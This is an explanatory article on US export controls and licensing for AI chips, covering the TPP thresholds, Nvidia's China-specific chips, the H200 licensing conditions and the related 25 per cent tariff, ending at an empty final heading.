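# Export controls and reporting rules for AI chips and cloud computing

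## What is controlled, and by whom

Export controls on AI chips let a government decide who abroad may obtain the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States has the most far-reaching controls, which it introduced in October 2022 and aimed chiefly at China. They covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them from the start, and in November 2026 the government added controls on overseas data centres that rent the chips out to Chinese companies. Duties to identify customers and report who they are have grown alongside the licensing rules. The system is still unsettled, and between January 2025 and November 2026 the government published a worldwide licensing scheme, declined to enforce it and then struck it from the regulations.

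### The chips and their makers

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is what AI models need. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and a computer runs it by multiplying big tables of those numbers. Training, the process that sets the numbers, uses the same arithmetic on a far larger scale.

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A large training run in 2023 or 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ operations, which would take one H100 at top speed 10¹⁰ seconds, or a little over 300 years. Ten thousand H100s at top speed would need less than two weeks. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so runs last weeks or months, and newer models take even more compute. A few smuggled chips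 are therefore of little use to a company that wants to train a leading model, because it needs a large cluster. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes large clusters as necessary for training the most advanced US models.

Few firms can supply AI chips. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both based in California, design most of the AI chips that companies outside China buy. Neither runs its own factories. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of their advanced chips, using American design software and machines that only a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese firms know how to build. A government with power over a few companies in this chain can steer most of the world's supply. It could not do this with a computer program, which anyone can copy. This power is weaker where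 a rival supply chain exists, and China is building one. The best-known product of the Chinese chain is the Ascend line of AI chips from Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company.

### The law and the office behind the rules

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the annual defence act. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, the President must control exports, re-exports and transfers of items within US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* allows controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary for certain ends, such as restricting goods that would add significantly to another country's "military potential" and so harm US security. The Act also commits the government to maintaining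 American leadership in science and engineering, a goal that both supporters and opponents of chip controls cite in support of their position.

Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, the President acts through the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does the daily work. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS administers and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (the "export regulations"), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS has issued most of its chip rules as interim final rules, which let the government put a rule into force before taking public comments.

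According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security staff, wrote the November 2026 rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets BIS's wording as a sign that departments had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

### From the list to the licence

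Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. An exporter begins with the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a number and a reason for control. AI chips are listed under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. A chip is listed there mainly because of its total processing performance (TPP), which combines its speed with the bit length of the numbers it handles. Goods without an entry, including most consumer products, are classed as EAR99 and seldom need a licence.

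The exporter then checks the destination. For most goods, a chart has an X wherever a licence is required; for AI chips, the regulations name the countries and country groups directly. Even when the destination alone does not require a licence, one can still be required because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with the goods, according to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015). A requirement based on what the buyer will do with the goods is called an end-use control. Some sales that would otherwise need a licence qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions.

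Everyone else applies to BIS, whose *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets a 90-day limit for deciding an application or referring it to the President. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must take a first step, such as asking for missing papers, approving the sale, announcing that it intends to refuse, or sending the file to other departments. Defense, Energy and State then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an interdepartmental committee decides. A department that dislikes the result can appeal to a higher committee, which votes by majority, then to a board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. The clock stops while the applicant answers certain questions, and it can stop while officials check a buyer abroad or wait for another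 government's assurances, so the process may take much longer than 90 days.

Officials judge license applications by a review standard that BIS publishes in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each sale with no default answer. Neither standard bans or permits sales outright, but which one applies matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to build a business on exports to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. Standards can also be much more specific. In August 2025, BIS told foreign companies with chip factories in China that it intended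 to license what they needed to keep existing plants running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade them.

Before refusing a licence, BIS sends the applicant a letter giving its reasons and allows 20 days for a reply. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after that letter, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. A false statement in the application papers voids the licence from the day of issue, and BIS may revoke any licence without notice.

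### Why American law follows a chip from Taiwan to Singapore

The regulations attach these duties to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS's *Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and includes the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. *Reexport* covers shipments from one foreign country to another, and *Transfer (in-country)* covers "a change in end use or end user" within a single foreign country. For example, a Californian firm that sends servers from Texas to Singapore exports them. The Singaporean buyer re-exports them if it sells them on to Shanghai, or transfers them if it sells them to another buyer in Singapore.

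None of these definitions clearly covers a customer in Shanghai who remotely uses a chip that never leaves Singapore. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the regulations. The November 2026 rule goes further, and WilmerHale's lawyers find it unclear whether the 2018 Act authorizes all of it.

Most AI chips, though, ship from TSMC in Taiwan, and American law applies to them because of the tools used to make them. Under the advanced computing section of BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip falls under the export regulations if it meets the description of a controlled AI chip and either the chip, the factory that made it, or an essential piece of equipment in that factory is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Advanced chipmaking uses so much American software and machinery that this covers practically everything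 TSMC makes for Nvidia and AMD.

The rule originally applied only to chips bound for certain countries or for companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended it to chips bound for any destination. BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies that decision as a major development.

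Goods can fall under the regulations without needing a licence. For example, a German firm that buys Nvidia chips from Taiwan for its own use is handling goods under US jurisdiction, but it ordinarily needs no permission. Since 19 November 2026, however, shipments of AI chips to or within Singapore have needed a licence, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent and the supplier reports the sale. Foreign companies such as Singaporean resellers have reason to comply because BIS can fine them and cut them off from American goods, which few technology businesses could do without.

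### The Entity List

BIS publishes the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and individuals whose activities the US government judges contrary to national security or foreign policy. Supplying most of them, wherever they are, requires a licence for every item under the export regulations, including EAR99 goods. Licence applications generally face a presumption of denial. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

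An entry can also carry a footnote that extends the direct-product rules, for that one company, to a much wider range of goods than AI chips. Huawei's entry has one. Between 2020 and 2024 the German engineering group Bosch supplied Huawei and its affiliates from outside the United States with about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software. In June 2026 Bosch agreed to pay BIS a penalty of about $36 million for these supplies, part of it suspended.

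The list restricts companies by name, which is a weakness because a listed company can set up a subsidiary under a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Two months later it suspended this change for a year (Federal Register, 2025).

### Aims and objections

BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access* (2024) gave the military reason first, that advanced AI can "enhance the speed and accuracy of military decision making", and added that it can help a state "monitor, track, and surveil citizens". BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which under a presidential order uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier texts had "Artificial Intelligence", warns of "more effective weapons of mass destruction" and "coordinated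 cyber-espionage". The third aim is to keep a lead, and BIS's motto promises national security "through technology leadership and vigilant export controls". The rules fit that broader aim better than a narrowly military one. They apply to companies from China and the other arms-embargoed countries whether or not those companies have military ties, and the main exception in the new data-centre control is for systems that recommend products or content to users.

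Opponents of tighter controls mainly worry that the United States gives up sales and strengthens China's chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in May 2025 that "the export control was a failure". Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* reported his claims that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had dropped from nearly 95 per cent at the start of the Biden presidency to 50 per cent, and that the controls had given Chinese rivals "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to move faster. Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) adds his complaint that Nvidia had written off billions of dollars. Huang has an obvious interest in looser controls, and his comparison starts in January 2021, 21 months before the first chip controls, so it cannot show how much of the fall they caused. The industry does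 not reject controls altogether. In its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) called them "an important tool for safeguarding national security". The dispute is over how far they should reach, and the government has argued both sides. When BIS made H200 sales to China possible in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling the chip there under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

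### The main rules by date

- October 2022: BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, as set out in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the range of chips and destinations, with effect from 17 November.
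- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment and new direct-product rules.
- January 2025: BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set up worldwide licensing, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packagers new checking duties.
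- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.
- January 2026: BIS began case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China.
- November 2026: BIS put controls on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, added licence duties for five countries and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, all in force since 19 November.

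## Which chips need a licence

An AI chip falls under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List if its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of silicon) are high enough. An exporter can calculate both from the manufacturer's data sheet and the size of the chip.

### The two formulas

BIS bases TPP on the multiply-accumulate, an operation in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C):

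TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulates the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this figure because manufacturers' data sheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives about the same result for both. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's number formats give different results, the exporter uses the highest. The exporter then adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip.

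TPP uses the speed a chip reaches without skipping multiplications by zero. Many AI chips can skip them, and manufacturers often quote the speed "with sparsity", meaning the speed when half the numbers are zeros. A TPP calculated from that figure is too high.

The second formula is simpler:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that factories adopted at roughly the 16-nanometre generation. Memory dies and logic dies made on older processes do not count, so a designer cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon to the package.

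A chip falls under the entry if it meets both conditions in any one row of this table.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The higher a chip's TPP, the lower its density must be to avoid the controls. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 avoids them only if its density is below 1.6, which takes about 3,000 square millimetres of advanced silicon, more than three and a half times the area of an H100. A chip with a TPP under 1,600 avoids them at any density, but a buyer would need about ten of them to match the peak speed of one H100.

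BIS reserved 3A090.a for the data-centre chips that worried it most. 3A090.b covers weaker chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. An exception called Notified Advanced Computing allows data-centre chips in 3A090.b to go to China without a licence. The exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other departments then have 25 days to object. Military buyers do not qualify. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips that need this notice now and may need a licence later.

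Chips that a company neither designs nor markets for data centres, such as most graphics cards for gamers, are excluded from both parts of the entry if their TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, they fall under 3A090.a, but exporters can use the notification route. BIS wrote the exclusion so that the controls would not cover more and more consumer chips as those chips got faster.

The thresholds date from October 2023. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the main changes in the November 2026 rule. They affect where and for whom a licence is needed, and none of them changes the thresholds.

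### Three Nvidia chips

Nvidia's data sheet (2024) lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. According to a footnote, the speed without sparsity is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying the lower figure by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 limit. The 16-bit figures give the same result. The 32-bit speed of 67 trillion operations a second would give only 2,144, but the highest result counts. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA H100* puts the die at 814 square millimetres, for a density of about 19.4.

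Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16, either of which gives a TPP of 2,368. The H20 is a cut-down H100 with the same 814-square-millimetre die, so its density is 2.9, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) also reports. At that density, 3A090.b starts at a TPP of 2,400, 32 points above the H20's. At the same speed but a density of 3.2, the chip would have needed a licence or a notification. The research firm SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" with its new chips for China.

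The B200 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, announced in 2024. It performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, so its TPP is about 36,000. That is seven and a half times the limit, so there is no need to calculate its density.

### Servers and other products

Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip above the 3A090 limits, so an exporter cannot avoid the controls by shipping an H100 inside a server. One company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt civilian products that include a single controlled chip. BIS refused, because exporters could then evade the rule by building chips into larger products. The entry applies only to general-purpose computers, so a DNA sequencer, for example, belongs elsewhere on the list. BIS also added paragraphs numbered ".z" to nine other entries, including those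 for encryption equipment, so that a product with its own entry still comes under the chip controls if it performs at that level. In April 2024 BIS clarified that computers need the 25-day notification whenever the chips inside them do.

Both entries apply their limits to each chip separately. A server with a single H100 therefore needs a licence for China, while one with eight H20s stays below the published limits, even though its combined TPP of almost 19,000 is higher than the H100's. The November 2026 control on overseas data centres instead adds up TPP across chips and sets a limit of 12 million.

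### The H800 and the test that BIS dropped

The first version of 3A090, which BIS issued in October 2022, already had a limit of 4,800 for a similar measure of speed, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out this condition (an ECCN is the number of an entry on the control list). The condition made technical sense because the thousands of chips in a training run must exchange partial results at every step, and slow links leave them idle.

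Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China with the same AI arithmetic speed but slower links. The H800 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. Its arithmetic speed was more than three times BIS's limit, but it needed no licence because its links were slower. Engineers could make up for part of the loss by arranging the work so that the chips exchanged less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

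By October 2023 BIS had concluded that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to controlled chips. It removed the transfer-speed condition. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that a chip was now controlled if it exceeded either the old performance limit or a new density limit. This change brought the H800 under the controls.

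The density limit was there to stop another workaround, cutting a large chip into small ones to get under the TPP limit. Four quarter-size H100s would each have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, and together they would equal the original. But each quarter would still have a density of 19.4 and need a licence, because cutting up a chip does not change how much arithmetic each square millimetre can do. To get under the density limit, a designer has to leave silicon unused. The H20, for example, has a full-size H100 die but gives the buyer about 85 per cent less arithmetic.

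### What peak speed leaves out

The H20 is weak at arithmetic but still useful for running language models, because their speed also depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the numbers that make up the model from memory.

Suppose a chip is answering a single user with a model of 70 billion one-byte parameters, all of which it must read to produce each token. The H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens a second. The H20 reads 4 trillion, which allows 57. The H20 needs less than a thousandth of a second for the arithmetic, about 140 billion operations per token, so memory speed is the limit. The H20 is therefore faster, despite having 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 would be over 20 per cent faster than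 the H100 at running language models.

The advantage does not extend to every use. When an operator serves many users together, the chip can read the model's numbers from memory once for all of them, but the arithmetic grows with each user, so the H100's faster arithmetic counts for more. It also counts for more in training and in processing long prompts. TPP still ranks these two chips wrongly for a common and valuable use, and it is the same for some other chips that perform differently. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, according to Nvidia, and therefore the same TPP, but its memory is over 40 per cent faster.

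| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | about 8 |

The US government has started to use memory bandwidth in rules that build on 3A090. When BIS eased its review of H200-class sales to China in January 2026, it required applicants to state each chip's memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link speed and peak power as well as its TPP, Mondaq (2026) reports. A 25 per cent tariff announced the next day applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within both ranges, while the H100 meets the TPP range but its memory is too slow. Entries 3A090.a and 3A090.b still have no test for memory.

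### The separate control on memory

All these chips use high-bandwidth memory for their fast memory, with memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. In December 2024 BIS added it to its export controls as 3A090.c, with compliance required from 31 December. BIS argued that advanced AI models and supercomputers need the memory's capacity and bandwidth. A licence is required to export it to Macau or any arms-embargoed country.

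The test resembles the one for density. Exporters divide the memory's bandwidth by the area of the stack or package, and the memory is controlled if the result is above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Each of the H100's five working stacks supplies 670 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives a result of about 6. The limit covers nearly every product that the industry would call high-bandwidth memory.

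The control on high-bandwidth memory does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, if the package's main function is processing. It therefore did not apply to the 96 gigabytes in an H20. The control mattered much more to Chinese companies that design their own AI chips, especially Huawei, because two South Korean firms (SK Hynix and Samsung) and one American firm (Micron) then made nearly all the world's supply.

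### A line that stays put while chips improve

The TPP threshold of 4,800 has not changed since October 2022. It was then just low enough to cover the A100, Nvidia's best AI chip of 2020, which has a TPP of about 5,000. By the Blackwell generation, the best chips were far above the threshold. The gap between the chips Chinese buyers can get without a licence and those everyone else can buy grows with each new generation, even if BIS makes no new decision.

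Some supporters see this as the purpose of the controls. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had rejected the earlier policy of staying "only a couple of generations ahead" in favour of the largest possible lead. One company replied in its comments on the 2022 rule that the United States would struggle to keep such a lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies.

The stronger objection, which follows from BIS's own reasoning, is that a fixed threshold does not account for how many chips China can make. In 2023 BIS described the items on its control list as "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and that China did not make. Huawei now makes AI chips with a TPP well above 4,800. Refusing to sell a chip that only matches them costs American firms a sale, and it holds China back only to the extent that Chinese factories cannot make enough of their own. BIS answered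 that it would regularly review the controls, including parameters that "over time may need to be reevaluated", and it asked the public for information on what Chinese suppliers could make. The case-by-case policy for the H200 in effect created a second, much higher threshold for how officials judge applications, but it did not change 3A090.

The formula uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. That works for Nvidia, whose customers would notice a false data sheet. It works less well for a contract factory that makes a chip for a little-known designer and must rely on the designer's claims about what the chip can do. Since January 2025 BIS has therefore told factories to presume that chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better fall under 3A090.a, unless they can show otherwise by one of a few routes. One route is to show that the chip has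 fewer than 30 billion transistors, which a factory can estimate from the area of the die and its manufacturing process. (The H100 has 80 billion.) Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the routes for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. Days later, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) described a reported halt that threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars.

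### Letters to single companies

BIS can also require a licence for a chip just below the control threshold without changing the threshold. The export regulations allow it to inform an individual company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular product, buyer or use requires a licence. The requirement can take effect immediately, without a published rule or public comment.

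BIS used this power before 3A090 existed. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that the government had ordered it to get licences before selling the A100 and H100 to China or Russia. In October 2023 the government told Nvidia to apply the new limits to its data-centre chips immediately, several weeks before the rule was due to take effect. BIS has argued against long notice periods, writing that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

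The H20 received the same treatment in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The letter thus covered properties that TPP does not measure. The government loosened its position on the chip within months. Nvidia had designed the H20 to meet limits that BIS published 18 months before the letter, so it had reason to feel that meeting them gave it little certainty. Buyers and competitors learn of a letter only if the recipient discloses it, and another seller of a similar chip may not need a licence until it gets its own letter.

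BIS has nevertheless kept and extended the tool. Under the November 2026 rule, it can require a licence by informing a party that particular items carry an unacceptable risk of ending up in a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

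## Licences for sales to Chinese companies

For more than three years, BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications to sell controlled AI chips to buyers in China. In January 2026, it dropped that presumption for the H200 and similar chips and forecast about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when denial is not the default.

### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

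A letter in April 2025 halted Nvidia's H20 sales. Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. AMD received approval for the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market.

In return for the approvals, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either". Former officials raised a related concern, noting that the United States had previously refused China's attempts to negotiate over export controls (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*).

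The share was also legally doubtful. Article I of the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State", and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for processing or considering a licence application. In 1998, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not collect a harbour charge on exports. Because the charge was a percentage of the cargo's value, the Court treated it as a tax and not as payment for a service. A 15 per cent share of chip revenue looks similar. The government could argue that the companies agreed to pay, but they could not sell the chips without the licences. The companies were also best placed to sue but had little wish to. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might examine the government's authority to take the money.

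### The president clears the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would let Nvidia sell the H200, and AMD sell the equivalent MI325X, to approved customers in China in return for a 25 per cent share of the sales. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has nearly seven times the TPP and faster memory. By late 2026, however, the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

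Trump justified the sales by saying they would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep American firms ahead of Chinese chipmakers, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the same argument. At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called the idea a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. The argument works only if Chinese companies may buy as many American chips as they want, but American volume limits and the Chinese government's own restrictions both limit those purchases.

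A year later, on 1 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified under oath to House members about how the two sides arrived at 25 per cent. He said that the president opened at 50 per cent, Huang proposed 15, and the president decided on 25, which Huang accepted. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pressed Huang about Nvidia's $25 million donation to the president's White House ballroom project, made a month before the H200 decision. KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that Huang said the two were unrelated.

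### Applying under the January 2026 rule

BIS turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The agency reviews an application case by case if the exporter meets all the rule's conditions, and otherwise applies the presumption of denial.

The first condition is that the sale must be an export from the United States to an end user in China or Macau. Covington (2026) notes that BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports, exports from abroad and transfers within China of the same chips. BIS also kept it for sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Nvidia can therefore ask for case-by-case review to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai, but not the same company's data centre in Kuala Lumpur.

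The chip must also have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 passes easily, at 15,832 and 4,800. The MI325X only just passes, with a TPP of about 20,900, and BIS seems to have set the limit to include it. Nvidia's B200 fails both tests. BIS counts the bandwidth of all memory connected to the chip, inside or outside the package, so moving memory elsewhere on the board doesn't help a chip qualify. The applicant must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.

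The volume limit caps the combined TPP that the applicant may send to China and Macau at half the combined TPP of the same product that it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. Every H200 has the same TPP, so in practice this limits the number of chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The allowance stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips.

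The limit also discourages Nvidia from designing chips for China alone, as it had done for years. Such a chip would have no sales in the United States, so a limit of half its American sales would be zero. BIS reinforced this by confining the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

The applicant must then certify that the exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that they will not divert factory capacity, anywhere in the world, from similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips on closely related production processes, so a company whose Blackwell chips are sold out would struggle to show that its H200 orders did not take capacity from them. Chips already in stock would not pose this problem.

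The applicant must also confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons uses, and that nobody on the Entity List is a party to the sale. Nobody on the list may have remote access to the chips either. To support this, the applicant gives BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer checks and of the physical security at the site.

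If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must also name any intended remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent company is in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, that means nearly every customer. According to Mondaq, BIS expects details including legal names, addresses, owners and intermediaries. The rule has no procedure for updating the list when customers change, though BIS could include one in an individual licence.

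A buyer that rents out the chips must also commit not to share the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of any model trained on them with users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop a cloud company from doing this with a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS did not discuss open publication in the rule, and an American exporter can do little to prevent it once the chips are in China.

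Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, have no owner from an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample it picks from each batch. It checks that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed do not exceed the figures in the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

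The tests would show whether a seller had shipped a stronger chip than it declared, but not who will use the chip or for what, which is the main worry about the sales.

BIS estimated that the 100 or so additional applications would add 28.3 hours of paperwork a year in total. Nvidia later said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year. Some of that time was spent negotiating the conditions of individual licences, and Chinese companies took part. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. In early 2026 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions. Nvidia passed them to the internet companies Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu, and the companies suggested edits. Kessler, the head of BIS, then asked Teter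 to present the Chinese companies' views on a call with American agencies.

It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. The department replied that agencies had long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants, and that the result was a "lengthy and robust set of licence conditions". Asking whether a buyer can comply is sensible, since a condition that no buyer can meet amounts to a refusal. But these buyers were helping to shape the limits on their own use of the chips.

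### The tariff that replaced the revenue share

The payment comes from a tariff, not from the BIS rule. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25 per cent tariff on certain imported AI chips from the next day. He acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

The tariff depends on the testing requirement. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and the natural route to a Chinese customer bypasses the United States. But BIS presumes it will refuse direct shipments, which count as exports from abroad, and the tests must take place in the United States. The chips therefore have to enter the country first, as imports, on which the Constitution allows duties. The government collects its 25 per cent when the chips arrive, not when they leave for China.

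The proclamation defines the chips by narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth. One pair of ranges fits the H200. Another, with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second, fits the MI325X. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies and most other domestic uses. A data centre qualifies only if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work. Mondaq's lawyers conclude that the tariff, though not specific to China, essentially carries out the president's promise to take a 25 per cent cut.

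The duty has a stronger legal footing than a share of export revenue. But because of its many exemptions, it falls mostly on chips that are imported and then re-exported, so an opponent could argue that it is in effect an export tax. The companies that pay it are again those that want the licences. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same percentage on its more advanced Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

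### Requested, approved and delivered

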